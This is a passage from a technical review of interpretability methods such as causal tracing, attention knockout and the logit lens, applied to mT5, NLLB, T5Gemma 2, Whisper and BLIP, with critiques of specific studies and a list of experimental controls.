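*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) applied most of these interventions to mT5-xl, a multilingual T5 from 2021 with 3.7 billion parameters and 24 layers each in the encoder and decoder. The researchers compared it with two decoder-only models, XGLM (2021, 7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (2024, 9 billion). They prompted the models in English and ten other languages, and kept only the facts that the model being tested completed correctly. For mT5, this left 1,543 of 3,853 facts in English (40%) and 358 of 4,124 in Japanese (9%).

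mT5's encoder received the sentence with a sentinel in place of the answer. The decoder received its usual start token and the same sentinel. If the model generated an article or other filler before the answer, Fierro and colleagues added those tokens to the decoder's prefix, so that the next token would be the first one of the answer. This makes the measurement possible, but it also creates an opportunity for the prefix to give hints.

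#### Causal tracing

The researchers added noise to the subject, as in causal tracing on GPT-2 XL. They then restored MLP or attention outputs in windows of three layers for mT5, four for XGLM and five for EuroLLM. They based their conclusions mainly on logits, because probabilities exaggerated the importance of some tokens.

In EuroLLM, restoring MLPs at the subject's last token had its main effect in the early layers. In mT5, the effect extended across all the encoder layers. XGLM had no early MLP site, even in English, although the paper later calls the site "consistent across models". All three models had a late site just before their final layers. Both MLPs and attention mattered at this late site, whereas attention had dominated there in GPT-2 XL.

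The band across mT5's encoder could mean that many layers contribute to recalling the fact. It could also arise because every MLP writes to the subject's state before the decoder reads it, so even the highest layers can restore information about the subject. Patching in windows of three layers also makes it slightly harder to tell which layer is responsible. A test like Meng and colleagues' experiment with frozen MLPs could help distinguish these explanations.

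In mT5, the first token of the subject mattered almost as much as the last. This is consistent with the encoder having no causal mask, which allows the first token to encode the complete name.

#### Cross-attention knockout

Fierro and colleagues tested when information about the fact reaches the decoder in mT5. They blocked cross-attention from the decoder's last position to chosen encoder positions, four decoder layers at a time, and measured the relative fall in the answer's probability. In the decoder-only models, they blocked self-attention in the same way.

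In all three models, blocking the subject had the largest effect in later layers. In mT5, information about the subject reached the last position only after about decoder layer 15. The effect of blocking the other words peaked twice in mT5 and EuroLLM, once in the early layers and once in the late layers. In XGLM, this effect was strongest in the early layers but lasted through the final layers. Information about the relation therefore did not clearly arrive before information about the subject, whereas it does in the three-step account of recall in English models.

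Fierro and colleagues also blocked attention from the sentinel's position inside the encoder and found that little information flows through that position. The encoder therefore doesn't seem to assemble the answer there, and the decoder has to gather what it needs from other positions.

In mT5, but not in the other models, the decoder's last position seemed to carry critical information from layer to layer. This probably has more to do with T5's training format than with facts. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the information is which sentinel, and thus which blank, the decoder is filling. Blocking the last position from attending to the sentinel in the decoder gave an almost identical curve, but this is only weak support because the sentinel is the last position whenever no filler precedes the answer. They attribute the flow to cross-attention, but cross-attention reads only from the encoder,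 so a decoder position can pass information to itself only through self-attention or the residual stream. By either route, losing the information about which blank to fill could give "Rome" a low probability without the model having lost the fact.

#### Where the answer appears

Fierro and colleagues also counted extraction events, using the same top-token test as Geva and colleagues. In mT5, these events came mainly from cross-attention, with peaks at decoder layers 19 and 22, and MLPs played a secondary role. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLPs extracted the answer in most languages, while attention dominated in English. Many MLP events had no earlier attention event, so the MLPs were not just repeating what attention had extracted. Extraction rates varied widely between languages, perhaps because the test counted only the top token.

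The extraction peaks locate the answer in the decoder, but they do not show which earlier step recalled it. The encoder could have written the city at "Colosseum" before cross-attention copied it, or cross-attention's value and output matrices could have turned a description of the landmark into the city.

#### Relation and language

In a further set of experiments, they copied the last position's state from an English prompt into another prompt at the same layer. The output shows what the state contained:

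| English source prompt | Receiving prompt | Output | What the patch transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | The relation, but not the answer |
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Paris | The answer |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es | Berlin (English spelling) | The language, but not the answer |
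| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es | París (Spanish spelling) | The relation, but not the language |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es | French | The language, but not the relation |

In mT5, patching could transfer the relation at decoder layers 15 to 21 and the language at about layers 15 to 19. When both prompts had the same relation, patching produced the receiving prompt's answer in English for 20% to 38% of pairs, depending on the language. It produced the source prompt's answer in the receiving prompt's language for at most 1.1% of pairs. The language was therefore usually determined before the answer.

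XGLM and EuroLLM encoded the relation before the language. The clearest evidence comes from pairs of prompts that share a subject but differ in both relation and language. The table gives the percentage of these pairs in which a patch transferred only the relation or only the language.

| Receiving language | EuroLLM, relation only | EuroLLM, language only | mT5, relation only | mT5, language only |
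|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 41.7 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Turkish | 56.9 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 9.3 |
| Russian | 61.7 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| Korean | 71.4 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| Arabic | 52.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Vietnamese | 3.9 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 12.3 |

Fierro and colleagues conclude that the relation and the language reach mT5's last position at about the same time. The language may arrive slightly earlier, since transferring only the language was more common than transferring only the relation in all ten languages tested. But both outcomes were rare, and each percentage is based on only 85 to 253 pairs.

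They suggest that mT5 does not need to read the relation early because every decoder layer has access to the same encoder output. In a decoder-only model, the prompt's states change from layer to layer, so the last position may have to read each piece of information when it is most accessible. This is plausible, but the last token of the prompt also differs between the models. It is an English or Spanish word in EuroLLM, but often the same sentinel in mT5. When it is the same sentinel, mT5's decoder state before the first cross-attention sublayer is identical for every question in every language, so patching it there cannot transfer anything.

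The comparison between models has other weaknesses. XGLM and EuroLLM received only prompts where the answer comes last, while mT5 also received prompts with the blank elsewhere. Each model's results cover only the facts it answered correctly, so the sets of facts differ. Fierro and colleagues note that they did not vary model size or test instruction-tuned models, that the dataset covers a limited set of relations, and that weaker mechanisms may exist alongside those they found. They also leave open whether mT5 represents language and relation separately. Qian and Scherrer's 2026 experiments have since separated language from content in newer decoder-only models. Repeating the mT5 experiments on T5Gemma 2 would require some changes because its decoder has no separate cross-attention.

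### Attention sinks in NLLB

Cross-attention weights can be a poor guide to which input words matter. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, recorded them in the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200 as it translated 1,000 English sentences into each of four African languages. They summed the weights over all layers, heads and decoding steps:

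| Target language | Content tokens | Punctuation | Language tags | Special tokens, mainly the end-of-sentence token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 16.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Kikuyu | 9.4% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 86.6% |
| Somali | 13.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 82.3% |
| Luo | 9.2% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 85.7% |

A token that receives a lot of attention without being relevant to the output is called an attention sink. The pattern is not limited to African languages. On 200 sentences translated into German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, content tokens received only 17% to 20% of the attention. Mutisya and Mugane suggest that the decoder attends to the end token when no content word is relevant, because the softmax forces the weights to sum to one.

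Ferrando and colleagues had found evidence for this explanation in older translation models. The value vectors of the end token and the final punctuation mark were close to zero, so a head that attends to them adds almost nothing to the decoder's state. In nearly every layer, the more weight the end token received, the more the output of the cross-attention step depended on the decoder's own state. Ferrando and colleagues also used the fifth layer of the German–English model to match source and target words. Raw attention weights gave an error rate of 47.7% against human alignments, compared with 38.8% for a measure that also accounted for the value vectors and the residual stream.

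When there is a sink, it matters much more whether attention is blocked before or after the softmax. Suppose a head puts 0.83 of its weight on the end token, 0.05 on "Colosseum" and 0.12 on everything else. Blocking "Colosseum" before the softmax multiplies the other weights by 1.05, while blocking the end token multiplies them by 5.9. If the end token's value vector is zero, blocking it before the softmax makes the head's output 5.9 times as large without removing any information. Setting its weight to zero after the softmax would leave the output unchanged.

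Blocking all the non-subject tokens, including the end token, would raise the weight on "Colosseum" from 0.05 to 1. A similar increase might affect the mT5 knockout if mT5 has a similar sink. Fierro and colleagues write that they set the "attention scores" to zero, but a score of zero before the softmax would not block anything. They probably set the weights to zero, which would not have increased the subject's weight.

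A patch to the end token's encoder output can also have an effect through the token's key alone. If the patch lowers that token's attention score by 1, its weight falls from 0.83 to 0.64, and the weight on all the other tokens roughly doubles. Patching the key and the value separately would reveal this effect.

Mutisya and Mugane recommend removing special tokens, language tags and punctuation from attention maps before analysing them, and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one. This makes content words easier to compare, but the model doesn't use the rescaled weights, which for Luo would be about 11 times too large. As evidence for the method, they report that a similarity score rises from 36.7% to 70.7% after filtering. But the score measures how close the weights are to a uniform distribution, so removing one very large weight would raise it in almost any model.

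Their results also suggest that patching with a forced prefix may not generalise to free generation. After filtering, the score was 70.7% when the decoder received the correct translation as its prefix and 53.8% when it used its own output. By their definition, attention was more concentrated in free generation, although they describe it as more diffuse.

### One softmax for encoder and decoder

In T5Gemma 2, a sink or a blocked position can also change how much the decoder attends to its own text. Zhang and colleagues merged self-attention and cross-attention to save parameters, which lowered the average benchmark score by about 0.3 points in their test. If $X$ contains the decoder's states and $[X;E]$ joins them with the encoder output, the attention weights of decoder position $t$ are

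$$a_t = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t\,\big([X;E]\,W_K\big)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $d_h$ is the head's dimension and a mask hides later decoder positions. The two kinds of position share the same key and value matrices.

Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its attention weight on "Colosseum", 0.2 on other encoder positions and 0.3 on the decoder's own text. Blocking "Colosseum" before the softmax doubles the other weights, so the decoder's text receives 0.6. If the model then fails, the cause could be the loss of the landmark or too much reliance on what the model has already written. In a model with separate cross-attention, the same intervention would shift weight only among encoder positions and leave self-attention in that layer unchanged.

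Lowering all encoder scores by the same amount also affects the two designs differently. As Gu and colleagues point out, a uniform change doesn't alter the output of a standard softmax, so it has no effect in separate cross-attention. In merged attention, lowering all encoder scores by 2 would reduce the encoder's total share in the example from 0.70 to 0.24. Blocking every encoder position before the softmax moves all the weight to the text in merged attention. In separate cross-attention, it would make the softmax denominator zero and the code may return invalid numbers, so it is better to set the sublayer's output to zero.

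T5Gemma 2 has no cross-attention module whose output one could patch. Patching the merged module's output also replaces what the decoder copied from its own text. To patch only the part from the encoder, one can split the weighted sum:

$$o_t = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{decoder}} a_{tj}\,v_j W_O \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{encoder}} a_{tj}\,v_j W_O$$

The split is exact, but the model normalises $o_t$ before adding it to the residual stream. Replacing the encoder part can therefore change the divisor and rescale the decoder part as well. Holding the divisor fixed prevents this, but the result then differs slightly from what the model would compute.

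### Cached keys and missing heads

The encoder output stays the same during generation, so software usually computes the cross-attention keys and values only once. Decoder code hosted on Hugging Face stores them at the first generated token and reads them from a cache at every later step. A patch to the encoder output after the first step therefore has no effect on cross-attention. A patch to the key or value projection at the first step stays in the cache for the whole answer, even if the hook (the code that makes the change) is gone. Reusing the clean run's cache in a patched run can hide the patch completely.

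Updates to the caching code can break cross-attention. In *T5 model error*, a user reports that T5 crashed in version 4.55.3 of the Transformers library but had worked in 4.51.3. A code change shown on SemanticDiff fixes a related fault in Whisper's decoder-only class, which received a cache where self-attention and cross-attention shared one slot per layer. A mixed-up cache might produce strange patching results without causing a crash, which would make the fault harder to notice.

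TransformerLens has a different problem, which is that its 2024 class for T5 lists the self-attention heads of the encoder and decoder but omits the cross-attention heads. Its combined weight matrices omit them too. If both stacks have 12 layers and each attention sublayer has 12 heads, the list contains only 288 of the model's 432 heads. A sweep over that list would miss the sublayers that extract most answers in mT5. TransformerLens labelled this T5 support experimental and warned users about the differences from GPT-style models.

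TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, wraps the original Hugging Face code and adds hooks to it instead of reimplementing each model, so researchers also have to consider Hugging Face's caching (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). It supports T5 and Flan-T5, and its `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.t5_block` module includes cross-attention as one of a decoder block's three sublayers. According to a project log on GitCode, the older 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter T5 checkpoints, which previously failed to load, now work.

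TransformerLens still has some gaps in its documentation and support for encoder-decoder models. Its general guide to hook names, *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, describes decoder-only models and lists no cross-attention hooks. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, head labels have the form "L0H0", which doesn't distinguish an encoder head from a decoder self-attention or cross-attention head. The option to generate text and return its activations together raises an error for encoder-decoder models. Researchers should therefore check the model's actual hooks to confirm that every decoder layer has one for cross-attention.

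Activations saved with the old version may also be incompatible with the new one. For GPT-style models, the old loader folded normalisation weights into the next layer and centred the weights that write to the residual stream. The new loader leaves the weights unchanged by default, according to the TransformerLens migration guide. The 2024 T5 class never processed the weights. T5's normalisation does not subtract the mean, so centring the weights can change what the model computes.

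### Controls

1. Patch a run with its own activations, which should change nothing. Then swap the complete encoder output under the same decoder prefix, which should give a recovery of 1.
2. Match the number of input tokens, and measure the first answer token that differs between the runs.
3. Patch the subject's positions, then all the other encoder positions instead. If both restore the answer, the information is not confined to the subject.
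4. If an encoder heatmap is flat, patch MLP and attention outputs separately, and repeat the state patches with the higher MLPs frozen.
5. Give a patched encoder output to one decoder layer at a time, and patch its keys and values separately.
6. In knockout experiments, leave the end token unblocked, compare blocking before and after the softmax, and block unrelated content words as a baseline.
7. With sentinel tokens, check whether the model still fills the right blank, for example with another city.
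8. Turn off caching, or rebuild the cache for every patched run, and compare a few results with a full recomputation.

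## Speech and image models: both methods on continuous inputs

Researchers can corrupt a prompt about the Colosseum by replacing its name with another landmark's. Recordings and images have no vocabulary to choose a replacement from, and the parts of two recordings or two images rarely line up. Whisper pads or cuts each recording to 30 seconds and converts it into 1,500 encoder positions of about 20 milliseconds each, so any two recordings have the same number of positions. But a word at positions 40 to 60 in one recording might be at positions 55 to 80 in the other, and patching position by position would then mix different sounds. Image models divide a picture into square patches, which causes the same problem when an object is in a different place in each picture.

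Adding noise is the easy way to corrupt an input because it leaves the layout unchanged but, as with text, it removes information without supplying an alternative. In a street scene, for example, noise can't turn a red traffic light green, and it also hides the road and the cars.

Meaningful contrasts are harder to set up in speech. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) patches between clips in which the same speaker says the same words with different emotions. In one dataset, 866 of 1,014 clips had such a match, but in another only 474 of 1,000 did.

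*Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, which can distinguish a question from a statement. It patches the position where the model gives its answer, which exists in both runs regardless of timing. As a control, it patches the same position at layer 1, with almost no effect. This control is weak because little information from the audio can have reached that position by then. Patching every position could push the answer the wrong way, which the paper treats as further evidence that the answer position is what matters. A simpler explanation is that replacing the states at all positions makes the model give its usual answer for the other recording, which may be wrong if the model makes little use of prosody.

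### The logit lens in Whisper's decoder

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to Whisper-large-v3, which has 32 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers. They compared it with Qwen2-Audio, which feeds the output of a Whisper encoder to a language model as a prefix.

The logit lens analysis used 100 recordings in each of six languages. In both Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, the token the model finally chose had a low average probability until about layer 20. Its probability then rose sharply, and predictions saturated around layer 25. Whisper tended to saturate earlier, but Qwen2-Audio generally gave the chosen token a higher probability.

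From about layer 25, the other top candidates also sounded more like the chosen token. The last layers may select among similar sounds, but some of the top five may also be spellings of the same word, since many tokens differ only in a capital letter or a leading space and sound identical.

In the logit lens, Whisper's top token had a probability of about 1 at layer 1 and almost zero in the following layers. Whisper uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this token is probably the decoder's latest input. From about layer 29, near the end, the top ten tokens increasingly included the token *after* the one Whisper was about to output. Whisper can attend to the whole recording at every step, so this later token may come from the audio rather than from a guess.

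### Fluent sentences from unfinished encoder states

Glazer and colleagues also fed intermediate encoder states to the decoder, a method they call Encoder Lens, which is essentially the same as DecoderLens. The encoder's final normalisation was again crucial, because the decoder had difficulty producing coherent text without it. They tested 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese.

| Encoder layers | Typical output from Whisper-large-v3 |
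|---|---|
| 0–22 | Nothing, or isolated punctuation |
| 20–27 | Sometimes a fluent sentence that starts like the recording and continues with unrelated text |
| 27–30 | Often a phrase repeated over and over |
| 31–32 | The correct transcription |

One English recording begins "Yes, I need repose. Many things have agitated me today". From encoder layer 26, the decoder produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." A Chinese recording includes an expression for "first- and second-tier" that contains the characters for one and two. From layer 30, the decoder output the numbers one to eight. In both cases, the decoder seems to have picked up a few words from the encoder and continued them with likely text.

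The results also differ from those for other versions of Whisper. As described earlier, Whisper-medium could transcribe a sentence almost perfectly from layer 15 of 24, and Shim and colleagues got slightly better Javanese transcripts from layer 29 of Whisper-large-v2 than from layer 32. In large-v3, which also has 32 layers, about 60% of the recordings produced loops, most consistently at layer 30. Its last two layers may convert the states into a form that the decoder needs, which would be another case of representational drift. This seems more plausible than large-v3 recognising words so much later than the other versions.

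### Repetition loops

Whisper sometimes falls into repetition loops in normal use too. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 Japanese and English recordings that tend to cause them. They replaced the output of one decoder sublayer at a time with its output on a clean recording that did not cause repetition, or set it to zero. Patching cross-attention at layer 23 stopped the loop in 76% of cases, and patching it at layer 18 stopped another 13%. Patching self-attention or MLPs had no measurable effect. Patching only head 13 in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%.

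The last figure can't be a share of the 102 recordings, since 79 would be 77.5% and 80 would be 78.4%. It may come from a subset or measure the average reduction in repeated text. The paper also describes the head as one of 640 in the model, but 640 is the number of cross-attention heads alone. The encoder and decoder each have another 640 self-attention heads.

The effect at layer 23 is too large to be a chance result of testing 96 sublayers, especially as the self-attention and MLP patches did nothing. It is good evidence that cross-attention can end a loop, but weaker evidence that layer 23 causes loops, because the patch brings in information from a different recording and might disrupt whatever keeps the loop going. Patching from another looping recording would test this. Glazer and colleagues suggest that a few components could be adjusted without harming normal transcription, but they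 report neither the accuracy of the repaired transcripts nor the effect on ordinary recordings.

Self-attention can still play a part in repetition despite the null result. A decoder that repeats itself has to draw on the text it has already written, and beyond the latest token it can do so only through self-attention. If heads in several layers can copy that text, patching one layer leaves the others working, as with the backup heads described earlier. Glazer and colleagues propose that a loop starts when cross-attention loses its place in the audio and that self-attention then maintains it. In an example they plot, the size of layer 18's cross-attention output peaks and then declines, while its self-attention output stays large. This fits their account, but a large output doesn't show that self-attention maintains the loop.

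Other experiments suggest that repetition loops depend on both the decoder and the audio representation it receives. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), masking 30% of the audio made Whisper-small insert 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops. Whisper large-v3 inserted 10,365 words, 35% of them in loops. The share was under 2% for Wav2Vec2, a speech recogniser used without a language model, but 49% to 57% for Granite-Speech, which compresses the audio heavily before passing it to a language model. The Encoder Lens results also suggest that the audio representation matters, since changing only the encoder states was enough to start loops.

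Patching the layers found in large-v3 is not a fix for every Whisper model. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) measured the ratio of transcribed to actual repeats on 1,440 clips in which a sound unit occurs a known number of times. The 95th percentile of this ratio was 1.00 for large-v3 but 18.3 for the smaller turbo version. Turbo has only four decoder layers, so it has no layer 18 or 23 to patch.

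### When white noise corrects a transcript

In another experiment, Glazer and colleagues used synthetic recordings of sentences with an unlikely word, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the more plausible word in 153 of 700 sentences. They then patched in activations from a run on white noise, using the formula

$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{noise}}$$

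where $\alpha$ is the strength of the patch. Surprisingly, this often restored the word that was actually spoken. It did so for 136 of the 153 errors, 130 of them through the encoder and 126 through the decoder. If 136 counts every error that at least one patch fixed, then 130 + 126 − 136 = 120 errors had a fix on both sides. The same calculation works for Qwen2-Audio:

| Where a patch restored the spoken word | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
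|---|---|---|
| Encoder or decoder | 120 | 142 |
| Encoder only | 10 | 29 |
| Decoder only | 6 | 5 |
| Neither | 17 | 75 |
| All context errors | 153 | 251 |

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the bias towards plausible words originates in the encoder, and that not all contextual decisions happen in the decoder. But the counts don't support attributing the error to the encoder or the decoder alone. For most errors in Whisper, one could have used the decoder patches to argue that the bias originates in the decoder.

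The number of patches is a further problem. Whisper's encoder has 64 sublayers and its decoder has 96. If each encoder patch had only a 3% chance of fixing an error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 64 would work is

$$1 - (1-0.03)^{64} \approx 0.86$$

which is about the 85% that the paper reports for the encoder. For the decoder's 82%, a chance of 1.8% per patch would be enough. Trying individual heads and several strengths would lower these figures further. Real patches are not independent, but the calculation shows how a high total can arise even if no single component matters much.

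The researchers do not explain in the main text or the appendix how they chose the component and $\alpha$ for each error, and they report no control patches. The formula also allows $\alpha$ above 1, which moves the activation past its value on white noise. A stricter test would be to choose one component and one value of $\alpha$ using half of the errors, then apply them to the other half. The researchers could also apply the patch to recordings in which the speaker really says "white rice", since a patch that merely favours unlikely words would turn some of those into "white lice".

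When a decoder patch restores the spoken word "lice", the unpatched encoder output must normally have contained enough information about its sound to identify it, because white noise contains no word and can't have supplied it. The encoder might also be biased towards "rice", but in those cases its output still contained evidence for "lice".

Glazer and colleagues offer further evidence that the encoder represents meaning. They trained probes to tell categories of words apart, and average accuracy at the last layer was 85.6%, where chance is 50%. But words in a category can also sound alike. Many country names end in "-ia" or "-land", and countries were the easiest category to recognise. The translation matching by Shim and colleagues, described earlier, is better evidence because the matching sentences were in different languages.

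### Text invented from silence

Whisper also writes text when nobody is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* tested 1,810 clips of silence, music and other sounds, and all three OpenAI versions wrote something for every clip. Yet Glazer and colleagues separated speech from non-speech perfectly with linear probes on the decoder's states at layers 10 to 28, though the task may have been easier because the speech and non-speech came from different datasets.

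Researchers have intervened at several places to reduce such output. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) masked decoder self-attention heads in large-v3. Masking head 1 lowered the hallucination rate by more than 30%. Masking any of seven other heads also lowered it, while masking any of the remaining 12 raised it. The experiment has 20 conditions, but the decoder has 640 self-attention heads, so "head 1" probably means the head with that number in every layer, and those heads may have different functions.

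*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) steers the last encoder layer because probes detected hallucinations best in the final encoder layers. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) intervenes in the decoder. If interventions in both the encoder and the decoder help, no single one is enough to show where the invented text originates.

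Text-to-speech models take tokens as input but don't produce them as output. *SpeechSplice* (2026) replaces the encoder output that reaches cross-attention to control how these models pronounce words. There is no single answer token whose logit could be measured, so the study uses Whisper to evaluate the resulting speech. Listeners' judgments differed from Whisper's results on eight names, and in seven of these cases the speech was correct and Whisper had recognized it incorrectly. An error in the evaluating model can therefore make a successful patch look like a failed one.

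### BLIP with noise and with matched images

BLIP, an image-text model from 2022, answers questions about pictures in three stages. An image encoder converts the picture into vectors, a question encoder processes the question using cross-attention to those vectors, and a decoder generates the answer from the question encoder's output.

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to BLIP in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used questions about colours, which the model answered with 80% accuracy, compared with 26% for locations and 3% for counting. To corrupt a picture, they multiplied its 577 vectors by random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. They chose this strength after trying values from 0.1 to 30, because weaker noise made recovery trivial and stronger noise made it impossible. They then restored one state at a time in the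 question encoder or the decoder.

On average over 200 examples, only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder had a clear effect. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process the image and the question separately until the end, or that the final layers may override what earlier ones contribute.

The architecture suggests a third explanation for the late peak. The noise stays in the image vectors, and later layers of the question encoder keep reading them. If we restore a state at layer 5, layers 6 to 11 can corrupt it again through cross-attention. A state restored at the last layer can't be corrupted again by the question encoder. We would therefore expect a late peak even if the model used the image much earlier. Freezing the later cross-attention outputs at their clean values would avoid this problem, but restoring one sublayer's output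 at a time would not.

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2025), Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues replaced the noise with matched pictures. One pair shows a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. Other pairs show the same kind of object in different states, or faces with different emotions. The model chooses between two answers, such as "happy" and "angry". Because the researchers patched states at text positions, the animals did not have to be in the same place in both pictures.

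With noise as the corruption, patching BLIP's MLPs again showed effects only in the last layers. With matched pictures, the middle layers also mattered, and cross-attention had a clear effect at the position of the correct answer. Pairs made by using an image generator to repaint part of the original picture gave similar heatmaps, though some of the generated pictures had visible faults, such as extra fingers.

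Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the new results more reliable partly because earlier studies also found that middle layers matter. That argument is weak because the best-known of those studies, by Meng and colleagues on GPT-2 XL, also used noise. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a stronger middle-layer peak than matched tokens did, while in BLIP it made the middle-layer effect disappear. Noise therefore doesn't distort results in a predictable direction.

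#### Three cross-attention heads

They then patched BLIP's cross-attention heads one at a time and looked for heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations above average in all three datasets. Three heads qualified:

| Head | Corruption that reveals it | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | Image and text | From the answer word to the matching part of the picture, such as the mouth for emotions |
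| Layer 5, head 3 | Image | Away from the named object, or, for faces, away from outlier patches |
| Layer 0, head 11 | Text | Away from outlier patches and evenly over the rest |

The outlier patches contain nothing relevant but receive very high attention from most heads, much like the attention sinks in NLLB. If the effects of BLIP's 144 cross-attention heads were normally distributed, about three would pass this threshold in any one dataset. Passing it repeatedly is the evidence that these three heads are special.

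Patching shows that the output depends on these heads, but their proposed functions, such as object detection, are inferred from their attention patterns. As in translation models, attention weights can be misleading without the value vectors. The second head, for example, attended strongly to the outlier patches in two datasets but away from them for faces, so one cannot infer a single function from its attention.

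In BLIP, patching had an effect of up to 20% after image corruption and 6% after text corruption. Golovanevsky and colleagues suggest that BLIP relies more on the image. However, their metric subtracts the corrupted logit difference from the patched one without dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so the larger effect may only mean that corrupting the image lowered the logit difference more. The results also cover only questions that BLIP answered correctly. On the dataset with the puppy and the goat, its accuracy was 16.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because answers had to match exactly, including capitalisation.

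A repeat of the BLIP experiment used LLaVA-1.5, a decoder-only model that places image vectors before the text. Patching heads at the answer word changed the logit difference by at most 0.016, but patching at the "Assistant:" marker after the question changed it by up to 0.4. Patching only at the position that worked best in BLIP would have missed these heads.

### Closer image pairs and newer models

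Two photographs that show different animals also differ in lighting, background and much else. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this by flipping a picture horizontally, which changes the correct answer from "left" to "right". It keeps only pairs where the model answers both versions correctly. But flipping moves almost everything in the picture, so restoring one region can't isolate the object the question is about.

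Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, built the closest equivalent to replacing one token. They made 60 pairs of images, and the two images in each pair differ in one detail that makes a request unsafe, such as the colour of a traffic light when the user asks whether to cross. The image generator also changed pixels elsewhere, so they pasted only the edited region, typically less than 3% of the picture, into the original.

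In three decoder-only models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, patching between the two versions of each image located the information that determined the verdict. It was in the edited region in early layers, in the text after the image in middle layers, and in the last token from a certain layer on. Gaussian noise worked less well. Adding it to the unsafe images changed the verdict to safe for only 28 of the 66 pairs that the models had judged correctly.

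The logit lens would have been a poor guide to the verdict. Removing one direction around the layer where the last token starts to determine the verdict erased most of the difference between safe and unsafe verdicts, but removing the direction that the unembedding uses to separate "Yes" from "No" did not. As in the three-coordinate model described earlier, later layers had to convert the verdict into a word.

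Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, still used noise, applying it to all the image vectors of five models. They asked about objects that were not in the picture and looked for components whose restoration helped more when the model had answered correctly than when it had hallucinated the object. In Llama-3.2-Vision, which reads images through cross-attention in 8 of its 40 layers, the strongest such component was a cross-attention sublayer, as expected if the method finds where image information enters.

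In all five models, restoring these components favoured the right answer on questions the model had answered correctly and the wrong answer on questions where it had hallucinated. This reversal, which Liu and colleagues present as a signature of hallucination, follows largely from the set-up, because restoring clean activations should move the output towards the clean run's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

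They also found that restoring a whole group of components had, on average, only 32% of the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. They conclude that the components are redundant, but a chain of components can produce the same pattern. If one layer passes image information to another, restoring either may be enough, and adding the two effects counts the same information twice. One could tell a chain from parallel copies by restoring the earlier component while holding the later one at its corrupted output, because in a chain the effect would then disappear.
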